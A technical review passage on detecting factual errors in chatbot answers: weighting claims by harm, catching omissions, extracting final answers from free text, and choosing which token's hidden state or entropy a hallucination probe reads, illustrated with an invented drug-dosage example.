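The exponent is a convention, because nobody has measured whether a 5 is fifty times as bad as a 1. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) avoids adding severities for this reason. Its scale only ranks them, with "stop your insulin" at 5 and advice to try a saline rinse at 1, and an answer's overall risk is the highest severity found in it. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test for financial agents, deducts 25 points for an error that reverses the core conclusion and caps the score at 60, however good the rest is. It counts claims that share an underlying error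 once, which matters when a splitter turns one wrong dose into three claims. A maximum or a cap suits a monitor better than a weighted average does, because adding true claims can't offset a serious error.

Tests of *VetScore* also suggest that harm weights are more useful in a total than in an average. With Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, the weights raised the rank correlation with expert scores from 0.67 to 0.74 when the score was the total harm potential of the unsupported claims. When the score was a proportion of each answer's harm potential, they lowered the correlation from 0.79 to 0.77. The expert scores came from applying the same formula to the experts' ratings of individual claims, so it remains unknown whether vets would agree with the overall scores.

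Harm weights fail when the important claim is harmless. If the user had asked when velmorane got its name, the year would be the whole answer, but its harm rating would still be 1.

### When the decisive claim is missing

Suppose the chatbot gives the right dose but leaves out the warning about blood thinners. Every claim in the answer is true, so precision is 100% under any set of weights. *VetScore* does not address omissions, and a probe that scores tokens cannot score a sentence the model never wrote. In the VITALERRORS results, removing the key fact even made the alarm go off slightly less often, because there was one fewer vital claim to get wrong.

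To notice the gap, a monitor needs a list from elsewhere of what the answer should contain. It can then compute weighted recall:

weighted recall = weight of the reference facts in the answer / weight of all reference facts

Wanner and colleagues had GPT-4o draw up such lists from source documents. For single-answer questions, the original answers contained 52% of the vital facts, and copies edited to remove the key fact contained 27%. Flagging every answer that lacked any vital fact was much less useful. It flagged 68% of the edited copies but also 54% of the originals. For open-ended questions, it flagged 91% of the copies and 87% of the originals. Incomplete edits may be partly responsible. The example in the editing prompt removes the first sentence of an answer about whether air is denser than water vapour, but keeps the last sentence, which repeats the answer.

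Jafari and colleagues found that six models writing biographies covered only 3% to 11% of the reference facts when all facts counted equally. The models covered a larger share of the few most important facts. The retrieved pages supported only 6% to 14% of what the models wrote, which suggests that the pages, like the answers, were incomplete.

In medicine, omissions may be the larger danger. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) tests AI systems on 100 cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions in these cases for the harm of taking or omitting them. Omissions made up more than 80% of the tested systems' severe errors, though the true share may be lower because the automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Each case needed its own list of actions with ratings from three physicians,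 which a chatbot's monitor cannot get for every new question.

### Does importance have a right answer?

A patient who takes blood thinners needs the warning more than anything else in the answer, while another patient can ignore it, and the monitor may not know which one is asking. On this view, a claim's importance depends on the reader, so no set of labels can be correct for everyone. Wanner and colleagues concede that "it is not entirely clear where the weight values come from". They think the weights would have to reflect users' preferences and might differ by topic or type of question. They add that nobody has established whether occupation matters more than birthplace in a biography.

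Other researchers choose the numbers for convenience. Doshi sets the weights by hand and intends them only to express relative severity. Wu and colleagues weight mild, moderate and severe harms at 1, 8 and 24. They chose these values because the ranking of the AI systems stayed stable around them. That stability supports the ranking, but it isn't evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

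Human raters agree somewhat on importance, but less than on facts. In the *VetScore* study, agreement was 0.62 on whether the evidence supported a claim and 0.46 on the claim's potential harm, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a similar gap among scientists who judged points in reviews of research papers. In 86% of cases, two experts agreed on whether a point was correct, and in 60% they agreed on its significance. Part of that gap arose because significance had three levels and correctness only two. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was about equal for the two (0.28 and 0.31), but it can be misleadingly low when most ratings fall in one category. Gwet's AC1, which also corrects for chance, was 0.82 for correctness and 0.44 for significance.

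The physicians in the study by Wu and colleagues seem to have agreed more. For 95.5% of the actions they considered appropriate or inappropriate, all three ratings fell within a three-point range on a nine-point scale. This standard is looser than exact agreement, and Wu and colleagues still describe harm ratings as subjective. They counted an error as severe only if all three physicians gave it the most extreme rating.

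This much agreement is probably enough to rank a dose above the year a drug was named, but not to rank the dose against the warning about blood thinners. A monitor needs only a few coarse levels if it checks every claim in the top one. When the reader is unknown, it can rate each claim for the reader whom an error would harm most. The dose and the warning are then both in the top level, and the monitor has to check two claims instead of one.

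## Finding the final answer in free-form text

If a question has a single answer, a monitor only has to find where the text gives it, without ranking claims. For example, someone who asks how many milligrams of velmorane a patient takes in two weeks wants one number. Once the monitor has found that number, it can compare it with a reference or read the hidden states at the number's tokens, where a probe often detects errors better than at the end of the text. Programs that grade benchmarks also extract final answers, from thousands of responses at a time, so most of the evidence about extraction comes from them.

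### A cascade of rules

The cheapest extractor is a cascade, a list of text patterns that a program tries in order until one matches. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, publish one in full. They test small language models as judges of other models' solutions, and they need each solution's final answer to establish whether it is right. For numerical questions, their cascade looks for:

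1. the value after the last "####", a delimiter that the prompt tells the model to put before its answer
2. the contents of the last `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box
3. a phrase such as "the final answer is"
4. an integer with commas, such as 12,000
5. the last number in the text

Each rule relies on a writing habit and picks out the wrong number when a response breaks that habit. In the invented responses below, the patient takes 4 mg a day for two weeks, so the right answer is 56 mg.

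| Rule that matches | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiter | "#### 28. Wait, that is one week. Two weeks take 56 mg." | 28 |
| Box | "The daily dose is `\boxed{4}` mg, so two weeks take 56 mg." | 4 |
| Phrase | "You might think the final answer is 28, but that is one week. Two weeks take 56 mg." | 28 |
| Integer with commas | "Two weeks take 56 mg. The trial enrolled 1,200 patients." | 1,200 |
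| Last number | "Two weeks take 56 mg. Store the tablets below 25 °C." | 25 |
| Last number | "The patient takes 4 mg on each of 14 days." | 14 |

All six responses lead a reader to the right number, but a monitor would flag all six. Passing a wrong answer is worse. If the model writes "#### 56. Sorry, two weeks take 28 mg", the monitor passes the response because 56 is correct, and the patient takes half the dose.

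The published description of the first rule differs from the published algorithm. According to the description, the program collects every value that follows a delimiter and returns the most common one, which helps when a model starts repeating itself. If a response gives 28 twice and then corrects it to 56, the program would return 28 under the description but 56 under the algorithm.

Before comparing numbers, the program also strips currency signs, commas and units. This is harmless in school mathematics, but if the list of units included grams and milligrams, "4 g" would match a reference answer of "4 mg".

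The cascade returned an answer for between 93.8% and 100% of responses, depending on the dataset and on which of two models wrote them. The rate was lowest for competition mathematics, where the patterns failed to match some formulas. These rates count every answer returned, right or wrong. For numerical questions, the cascade's final step accepts any number, so it fails only on responses without digits, and a rate near 100% is weak evidence that it works well.

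### The same text with different scores

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how much the choice of rule matters by scoring the same responses with three extractors. The responses were answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Taking the last number gave an accuracy of 90.4%, and taking the number after the delimiter gave 87.9%. A looser rule, which searched for "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equation before falling back on the last number, often picked up an intermediate step and gave 54.6%.

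Taking the last number worked well here because short solutions tend to end with their answer. The forty-sentence velmorane answer ends with storage advice, so its last number could easily be a temperature.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems in cybersecurity benchmarks. One benchmark asks for a severity rating on the final line, but its extractor takes the last rating anywhere in the response. The two rules disagreed in 30.4% of the cases where at least one found a rating. Another benchmark's extractor takes the first option letter it finds, which left a model that answered in free prose 48 points behind its peers. On one benchmark, a faulty setting made every request to GPT-5.4 fail, yet the model still scored 0.3% because the extractor took letters from the error messages and some happened to match correct options.

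A lenient fallback can also reward models for ignoring instructions. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, used to score the boxed answer if there was one and otherwise search the text for an option letter. One model that boxed its answer on 6% of exam questions ranked two places above a model that boxed 95% and was therefore almost always scored by the stricter rule. The benchmark now counts a missing box as wrong and reports the share of readable responses beside each accuracy score.

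### Asking a second model for the answer

A language model can interpret phrases like "Wait" and "You might think", but a fixed pattern can't. The monitor gives the model the question and the response, with instructions to copy out the final answer, as Orgad and colleagues mostly do, or to write NONE if there isn't one.

*xFinder* (2024) trained small models to extract final answers from free-form text. One with half a billion parameters extracted the right answer in 97% of test cases, and one sixteen times larger did about equally well. GPT-4, used with a prompt, extracted the right answer only about 70% of the time on question types outside the training set. Current models probably do much better, but recent studies more often report how many answers they extracted than how many of those were right. For example, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026)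 used GPT-4o-mini and a cascade of pattern-matching rules to find a usable answer in 99.9% of about 102,000 multiple-choice responses.

In that study, the cascade took over when GPT-4o-mini returned NONE. A monitor should not copy this arrangement, because NONE may mean that the response contains no answer, and a cruder search may then produce one from the surrounding prose.

The second model can also solve the problem itself and report its own result, or miscopy "40 mg" as "4 mg", as splitting models sometimes do. Searching the response for the copied words catches most of these errors and shows the monitor where the tokens are. If the words occur twice, the monitor can check both places.

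### Separating the reasoning from the answer

Many wrong extractions come from numbers in the working, so it helps to remove the working first. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) do this in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*. For reasoning models such as Qwen 3, they split the response at the marker that closes the reasoning trace. For models without a marker, they split at the last blank line, or at the last line break if there is no blank line, and treat everything after the split as the answer. They exclude responses with no line breaks from their analysis of answer uncertainty.

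The blank-line rule fails if the last paragraph is about something other than the answer, such as storage. Grünefeld and colleagues refined their rules by inspecting samples from every combination of model and dataset. An operator would have to repeat that work for each new model.

Some reasoning traces hit the 2,048-token limit before the marker appeared. In those cases, the researchers inserted the marker and let the model write up to 512 more tokens, but they still had to discard about 10% of the samples from DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.

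For the remaining samples, they used patterns to extract each answer and compared it with the reference. GPT-5 rechecked the mismatches, since the same answer can be written in different ways, such as 0.5 and 1/2. It did not recheck the matches, so a response would still count as correct if the patterns extracted the right number from a wrong answer.

### What failed extraction costs

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 80 models are less confident when they are wrong. The prompt asked for a short explanation, an option letter and a confidence level in a fixed format. On average, the researchers dropped 17% of responses because they could not extract the answer or a measure of confidence. For Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, they dropped up to 5,000 of about 12,000 responses. Some responses implied an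 answer without stating it. Others were empty, broke the format or hit the token limit mid-reasoning.

The remaining responses may also contain extraction errors. One of the printed patterns accepts any capital letter from A to J after "Answer:", so on its own it would extract D from "Answer: Definitely C".

Dropping responses can also distort the results. Models probably run out of tokens more often on hard questions, so the remaining questions are easier. This might explain why Phi-4-reasoning, with 14 billion parameters, reached 91.5% accuracy in this study, while DeepSeek's far larger reasoning model reached 84.6%. Berriche and colleagues found an extreme case, where Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers across 1,000 questions. Both were right, so its accuracy was 100% under the benchmark's formula. It was 0.2% when every question was counted, and 70.9% with a repaired pipeline.

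Token limits alone can cause most of a model's measured errors. When Verma limited Qwen3-8B to 256 tokens, 59% of its responses were cut off and its accuracy was 52%, compared with 93% at 1,024 tokens. With the model's reasoning mode on, the 256 tokens ran out before any answer began. The model still scored 8.4%, presumably because the extractor took numbers from the unfinished reasoning.

Dropping a response shrinks a study's sample, but in a monitor it leaves the response unchecked. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the monitor recognises 90% of the errors it reads, it catches 90 errors when extraction always works. It catches about 75 if extraction fails for 17% of all answers, right and wrong alike, and about 59 if extraction fails for 34% of the wrong ones.

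### Turning each claim into a short question

A long answer to an open question has no final answer to extract, but each of its claims can become a question that has one. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) uses this to look for claims that a model made up to fit its own text. A model that gets someone's profession wrong at the start of a biography then invents a matching career. Further samples of the biography may repeat the mistake, so comparing them reveals little. But if the researchers ask the same model only about the profession, its answers vary.

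The model first writes five long answers to the same prompt and splits them into claims. For each claim it writes up to three short questions, then answers each question three times in a new session without the long text. The claim "The usual adult dose of velmorane tablets is 40 mg" might become "What is the usual adult dose of velmorane tablets?" The model then estimates X, the share of the short answers that contradict the claim or the claims before it. The claim's faithfulness is:

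F = 1 − (average of X over the claim's questions)

If the short answers to a single question are 4 mg, 4 mg and 40 mg, X is 2/3 and F is 1/3.

Because an invented claim can lead to others, doubt about one claim carries over to those after it and fades with distance. The weight for claim i adds up the doubt from every claim j up to and including it:

Wᵢ = Σ (1 − Fⱼ) e^(−λ(i − j))

Here λ sets how fast the doubt fades. The method combines W with S, the share of the five long answers that support the claim. The published formula for uncertainty is U = S × W, which gives zero uncertainty to a claim that none of the five supports, so the experiments presumably reversed one of the terms.

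IUQ separated true from false claims with an average AUROC of 0.864 on biographies and 0.740 on a wider range of topics. S alone reached 0.833 and 0.723, so the questions added only about 0.03 and 0.02. The benefit of short answers is clearer for entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. For the five open models, the highest entropy among a claim's tokens in the long text gave an AUROC of 0.64 on biographies and 0.54 on the wider topics. Entropy in the short answers gave 0.72 and 0.60, though part of the difference may come from how the two measures combine tokens.

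The questions take a lot of computation. For each long answer of about 19 claims, GPT-4o generated some 42 questions and 126 short answers. At the same rate, the forty-sentence velmorane answer, with its 200 claims, would need about 1,350 short answers. A monitor could avoid most of this computation by ranking the claims first and generating questions only for the most important ones. The method also can't catch a mistake that the model makes every time. If the model has learned an incorrect dose of 40 mg, it will give that dose in every session and the claim will look faithful.

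### When the text states no single answer

All of these methods assume that the text states a single answer. Even IUQ needs a question with one short answer for each claim. Someone who asks whether velmorane is safe may be told that it is, unless they take blood thinners. An extractor that must return "yes" or "no" would drop this potentially life-saving warning about blood thinners.

A monitor's extractor should therefore be able to report that it found no single answer and, if possible, why. If the response broke off, the operator can let the model finish. If the monitor instead inserts a marker to make the model answer, that answer is new text, so checking it does not check what the user read. If the answer is only implied, a second model can work out that 4 mg on each of 14 days makes 56 mg, but a probe has no answer tokens to read. If a response gives both 28 and 56, the monitor should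 check both, because a hurried reader may stop at the first.

Conditional answers and general accounts need the slower methods, which check the claims one by one or score every token. If the monitor still can't read a response, it should send it to a person or a judge that reads the whole text, not pass it by default. The operator should track the share of failed extractions for each model. A sudden rise after an update may only mean that the model has changed its format, but more of its answers will go unchecked until someone fixes the extractor.

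## Where in an answer the model's hidden states reveal an error

Once a monitor has found the "40" in the velmorane answer, it can apply a probe to the hidden state at that token. Most earlier probes read a fixed position, such as the last token of the question or of the answer, because that takes no search. Orgad and colleagues measured how much this reduces accuracy. Later studies support other positions, including the first token of a false phrase and the end of the first sentence, but much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they measured.

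### The peak at the exact answer

Orgad and colleagues put questions from ten datasets to four open models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The datasets cover trivia, film roles, mathematics, the sentiment of film reviews, and working out whom a pronoun refers to. The models could answer at any length. The researchers labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference. They then trained a linear probe (a logistic regression) to predict these labels from the hidden states at one token and one layer, and repeated this for many tokens and layers.

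For factual questions, they located the exact answer tokens by searching the text for the reference answer. If the text did not contain the reference answer, they prompted Mistral-7b-instruct up to five times to copy out the short answer, until the copy matched the text. They dropped questions for which this failed.

Nearly all the datasets and models showed the same pattern. A probe already does fairly well right after the question. Its accuracy falls as the model starts writing, peaks at the exact answer tokens, and rises again towards the end of the text, but to a lower level. The table shows the AUROC for three datasets with the two instruction-trained models. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, and Winobias tests how models interpret pronouns in sentences about stereotyped professions.

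| Model | Dataset | End of question | Last exact answer token | Last token of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Mistral 7B | Math | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | Winobias | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | Math | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Winobias | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

For this Mistral model, moving the probe from the last token to the exact answer raised the average over all ten datasets from 0.77 to 0.87. The gain varies a lot, and for Llama on TriviaQA it is only 0.02. But on the questions about film roles, probing the last token worked slightly better than probing the exact answer for both base models. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, probing base Mistral at the end of the question scored 0.88, compared with 0.84 at the exact answer.

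Simpler detectors can also improve when restricted to the exact answer tokens. One needs no training and uses the lowest probability the model gave to any token it wrote. With base Mistral on TriviaQA, its score rose from 0.82 over the whole answer to 0.85 over the exact answer tokens, about the same as the probe's. With instruction-trained Mistral on Math, it rose from 0.50 to 0.75, still far below the probe's 0.92.

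A probe at the end of the question measures how likely the model is to answer correctly, which is useful but doesn't show whether a particular answer is correct. If the chatbot says 4 mg in one session and 40 mg in another, the probe gives both answers the same score, because it reads a state that precedes them. A probe on the exact answer can score them differently. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and selected the one that this probe rated most likely to be correct. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions where the model had no clear preference for the right answer.

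Orgad and colleagues found correct answers by searching for the reference and wrong ones mostly by prompting a model. This could inflate a probe's scores at the exact answer tokens, because the probe might learn to recognise the extraction method. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, used GPT-4o to extract every answer, right or wrong. With base Llama 3 8B, their probe scored 0.78 on TriviaQA and 0.82 on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts, compared with 0.82 and 0.81 for Orgad and colleagues. Any inflation is therefore probably small.

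### Probes that fail on other tasks

The position carries over between tasks much better than the probe does. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each dataset and tested them on the others. The transferred probes rarely did better than a detector that needs no training and uses only the model's output scores for the exact answer tokens. Most of the probes' scores were above 0.5, but given this comparison, that is weak evidence that models represent truth in the same way across tasks.

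The trained detectors transferred mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall or two kinds of common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several separate signals of truthfulness, and they advise caution in deploying such detectors. A hospital could reasonably expect the dose tokens to be a good place to look for errors, but it would need labelled medical answers to train the probe.

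### The first token of a false span

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, examined false phrases token by token. They used RAGTruth, a collection of answers and summaries that models wrote from supplied documents. Human annotators had marked every span that the documents contradicted or did not support. The study covered four models, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Each model's text contained between 1,395 and 1,953 marked spans, with a median length of six to eight tokens.

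Snel and Oh measured how uncertain the model was about each token, mainly by entropy, and did not use hidden states. For the first token of a marked span, entropy separated unsupported from supported text with an AUROC close to 0.8 for every model. For later tokens in the span, no measure had an AUROC much above 0.5.

Suppose, for example, that the chatbot writes "Helena Marsh discovered velmorane", and the name is made up. Before "Helena", hundreds of names were possible and the model had no good reason to prefer one. After "Helena Mar", the rest is easy to predict, and "discovered velmorane" would follow just as easily after the right name. The uncertainty therefore shows where the model chooses the name, and the model continues confidently from there.

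The 0.8 figure is an average over many responses. The result varied widely within single responses, so a monitor could not rely on it for any one answer. Snel and Oh also describe their test as a simplified analysis rather than a working detector.

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, found a similar signal in short factual answers. They take the first token that carries content, skipping any preamble, and compute

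φ = 1 − (entropy of the K most likely tokens, scaled to run from 0 to 1)

φ is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one token and 0 when it spreads its probability evenly over all K tokens. On two sets of factual questions, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, φ detected errors as well as or slightly better than a method that needs much more compute because it generates ten further answers and checks how many agree in meaning. Gabriel and Wang note that φ has limits with long texts and with confident falsehoods, which IUQ can also miss.

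### The end of the first sentence

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, found that a probe on hidden states works better at the last token of the first sentence than at the last token of the answer. Simple rules find the end of that sentence, so the method needs no second model.

The benefit depends on how a model ends its answers. Answers to questions were limited to 30 tokens in these tests. Mistral 7B usually stopped after one sentence, so the two positions were often the same or nearly so. Llama 3.1 8B often kept writing until it reached the limit, and the gain was much larger for it. In one answer, it wrote twice that a radio station is in the Ozark Mountains and was cut off while writing it a third time, so a probe at the last token reads a hidden state from the middle of a redundant sentence.

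Cutting the answer short can also remove a correction. When asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, Llama began with "No", then stated that both were American and ended with "So the answer is yes". Keeping only the first sentence would keep the initial claim and lose its later reversal.

Wang and colleagues propose the end of the first sentence as a lower-compute substitute for the exact answer tokens, which they consider impractical to find because doing so requires the correct answer and often a second model. However, the correct answer isn't always needed. Orgad and colleagues used reference answers to save computation, but in a trial on 1,000 trivia questions, each of their four models extracted the short answer from its own text with a success rate of 95% to 99%. Running an extractor does take extra computation, but Wang and colleagues compared their position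 only with the last token, so their results do not show how much accuracy is lost by not using the exact answer tokens.

For the forty-sentence velmorane answer, the method would be useless, because the wrong dose comes 22 sentences after the token that the probe reads.

The same study shows that the choice of layer matters about as much as the choice of token. Wang and colleagues kept the probe at the last token and compared seven rules for choosing a layer. With Llama, the average AUROC over five datasets was 0.60 for the worst rule and 0.73 for the best. The best rule estimates how many independent features it takes to describe the hidden states at each layer, and picks the first layer where this number reaches a lasting peak. These layers tend to be in the middle of the model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent meaning, while the last ones return to the details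 of wording to produce the next token.

### Verdicts on words that assert nothing

A monitor reading unfamiliar text isn't given the position where each claim ends. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that this undermines any probe tied to a fixed position. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", no token before "Latvia" can be true or false. Yet when they applied a common kind of last-token probe to every word of such sentences, it produced confident classifications for words like "the", "city" and "of". In one test they embedded a false statement in a question. The probe's score was 0.39 at the full stop, correctly leaning towards false, but rose to 0.95, meaning true, at the question mark that ended the text.

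These probes have only two classes, true and false, which causes a second problem. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote statements about made-up places, drugs and diseases, such as "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia". A model can have no information about these, so a good probe should abstain. The two-class probes often confidently classified the statements as true or false, even though the researchers had given them a way to abstain. They could make the same mistake with a drug that came onto the market after the chatbot's training.

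Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad propose a probe trained on whole sentences. To detect truth, they treat each sentence as a bag of tokens and assume that a true sentence has at least one token that carries the signal and that other sentences have none. A first classifier ranks the tokens in the true sentences, and they train a second classifier on the highest-ranked ones. They train two more probes to recognise falsehood and missing knowledge, then combine all three.

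Across 16 models and three datasets, this probe beat a three-class probe trained on last tokens in 46 of 48 cases. That result may overstate the difference, because the researchers appear to have scored the last-token probe by its highest score anywhere in the sentence, which it wasn't trained for. When they applied it only to the last token, it performed about as well as the new probe on the kind of statement it had been trained on. The new probe's main advantage is that it still works when the location of the relevant tokens isn't specified.

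Its training did use that information, though. All the statements follow fixed templates, and the researchers specified which part of each one could be true or false. To train the method on chatbot answers, someone would first have to mark those parts in free text.

### How far the results conflict

| Study | What it reads | Text | Favoured position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues | Hidden states | Free answers to questions with one right answer | Last exact answer token |
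| Snel and Oh | Uncertainty about the next token | Answers and summaries based on documents | First token of an unsupported span |
| Gabriel and Wang | Uncertainty about the next token | Short factual answers | First token with content |
| Wang and colleagues | Hidden states | Answers of up to 30 tokens | End of the first sentence |
| Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad | Hidden states | Single statements from templates | Wherever the claim becomes true or false |

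The results seem to conflict most over whether the first or the last token of an answer better reveals an error. Orgad and colleagues tried a probe at both, and the last token worked better. But a probe and an entropy score at the same token use different information, because a model computes the probabilities for a token from the hidden state at the token before it. The entropy at "Helena" therefore reflects the model's state before it had written any of the name, while a probe at the last token of "Marsh" reads a state that takes in the whole name. Both results can be true, because uncertainty is greatest before the model chooses a name and the choice can be judged only once it is made. A monitor with access to the model could collect both signals from one answer. If the answer is a single token, as "40" perhaps is, the first and last tokens are the same.

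Snel and Oh suspect that hidden states would show an even stronger advantage for the first token, but they did not test this. The result from Orgad and colleagues suggests otherwise, at least for short answers to direct questions, such as the name of a city. The pattern may differ for a false span of eight tokens in a summary.

Probing at the end of the first sentence hardly conflicts with probing at the exact answer. In an answer of one or two sentences, the first sentence usually ends just after the model gives its answer, and Orgad and colleagues found that the token right after the exact answer works almost as well as the answer's last token. This finding also explains why last-token probes do well on the templates of Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, such as "The city of Riga is in Latvia.", where only the full stop comes after the deciding word.

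Researchers still disagree about how useful the last token of a longer text is. Many use it because its hidden state can draw on everything before it. The results from Orgad and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues suggest that much of the usable signal has faded by then, even in fairly short answers. None of the five studies compared all these positions on the same texts, so the size of each advantage is uncertain.

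### Where the signal at the answer comes from

Luo and colleagues studied what a probe detects in an answer by blocking parts of the model's attention, the mechanism by which it uses earlier tokens when it processes a later one. For a question such as "What is the capital of South Carolina?", they stopped all later tokens from attending to the key words, "capital" and "South Carolina", then checked whether the probe's verdict on the answer changed.

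Luo and colleagues call an answer question-anchored if the block changed the probe's verdict and answer-anchored if it did not. Because this rule defines the two groups by their response to the block, the better evidence that they differ comes from further tests. When the researchers replaced the question's subject with one from another question, the probe's verdict changed far more often for question-anchored answers. When they deleted the question and ran the model on the answer alone, the probe's scores shifted a lot for question-anchored answers and hardly at all for answer-anchored ones.

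Question-anchored answers were also more often correct and tended to concern well-known people and things, while answer-anchored ones were more often about obscure subjects. If a model has learned a fact, its hidden states at the answer seem to reflect whether the answer fits the question. If it hasn't, the probe has to rely on features of the answer itself, perhaps those typical of a guess. An answer about Velmorane would probably be answer-anchored. A probe might then detect that "40 mg" looks like a guess, but it would have little basis for detecting that the figure is right for the patch but wrong for the tablet.

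This helps to explain the peak at the exact answer. At the end of the question, the model has not yet written an answer whose fit could be judged. At the last exact answer token, the hidden state can combine the question with the complete answer. After that, it must also support what the model writes next, which may weaken the signal. This last explanation is a guess, because Luo and colleagues also found both groups of answers at the final token and did not study why the signal weakens.

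These findings also led to a better detector. It predicts which group an answer belongs to, then strengthens or weakens the attention from the answer to the question's key words. With Llama 3 8B, this raised the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.94 on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and from 0.70 to 0.79 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. The adjustment applies only during detection, so a monitor would have to run the finished answer through the model again.

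### Larger and newer models

Luo and colleagues used twelve models, including Llama 3 70B and two Qwen3 models that reason before answering, the larger with 32 billion parameters. They found both kinds of answer in all of them. The ordinary probe at the last exact answer token also works on the 70-billion-parameter model, but size has no consistent effect:

| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
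|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

These figures show that the exact answer is a usable position in a larger model, but they don't show whether it is the best one, because Luo and colleagues give no such scores for other positions. The comparisons of positions by Orgad and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues cover only models of up to 8 billion parameters, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested models of up to about 15 billion. Snel and Oh went up to 70 billion, but with Llama 2, a model from 2023, and they did not use hidden states.

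Recent papers still differ on which token's hidden state to read. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) reads either the state before the answer begins or the state at the second-last token. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) tests both the last token of the prompt and the last token of the answer, because earlier studies disagree about which is more informative. It uses three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and questions that mix Hindi and English.

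An operator of a much larger model would therefore have to repeat the comparison on its own labelled answers, and should include a detector that uses only each token's position in the text. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a similar detector on models that describe pictures, using only the position at which an object first appears in the description. It matched established detectors that use the models' internals, and for some models it was the best or second-best method. A probe with a good score may therefore have learned little more than where in a text errors usually occur, and would help little with an error in an unusual place. Detectors that score every token as the model writes are especially prone to this problem because they compare tokens from all parts of a text.

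## Scoring every token as the answer is written

A detector that scores every token removes the need to find the claim first. On the velmorane answer, it should give a thousand harmless tokens low scores and "40" a high one, and it can raise an alarm before the chatbot finishes the sentence. It has to learn which tokens to score high from labelled examples, so its quality depends heavily on the labels, which range from one for every name and number to one for the whole answer.

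### Labels for names, dates and numbers

Obeso and colleagues started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that call for long factual answers, and added about ten times as many prompts on specialist topics, biographies, scientific citations and court cases. Open models answered the prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4 then copied out the names, dates, quantities and citations in each answer. It searched the web for each one and labelled it as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The last two labels count as errors. The researchers discarded any copied text that they could not match to the answer, so every label applies to known tokens, whereas a pipeline such as SAFE labels rewritten claims.

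The detector is an ordinary linear probe. It reads the hidden state about 95% of the way through the layers (layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B) and scores each token as soon as the model has processed it.

### Why the loss needs a maximum

Training adjusts the probe's weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the scores move away from the labels. For one score p and one label y, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

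BCE(y, p) = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

The difficulty is that a labelled span is often longer than the error in it. Suppose Claude marks "born in 2002" as false because the person was born in 2001, and the model splits the phrase into "born", "in", "20" and "02". Only "02" is wrong. The hidden states at "born" and "in" precede the year, so they can show at most that the model is unsure of it. Here are two possible probes, with losses in natural logarithms:

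| Probe | "born" | "in" | "20" | "02" | Loss summed over tokens | Loss on the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| Flat | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The sharp probe is better for monitoring, but the token-by-token loss favours the flat probe, which would probably also give "born in" a high score before a correct year. A loss on the highest score alone favours the sharp probe. For a correct span the label is 0, so this loss is small only if even the highest score is low.

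Obeso and colleagues combine the two:

L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ wᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ over the tokens i in s)

The first sum runs over all tokens i and the second over the labelled spans s. The weight w is 10 for a token inside a span and 1 for any other token, because there are far more tokens outside the spans. During training ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe first learns from every token and later concentrates on the most informative token of each span.

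### Results on long answers

The table shows the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. Semantic entropy, the comparison method, samples ten continuations from the point just before a name or number and measures how much they differ in meaning. Adapters are small trainable additions to the model's layers.

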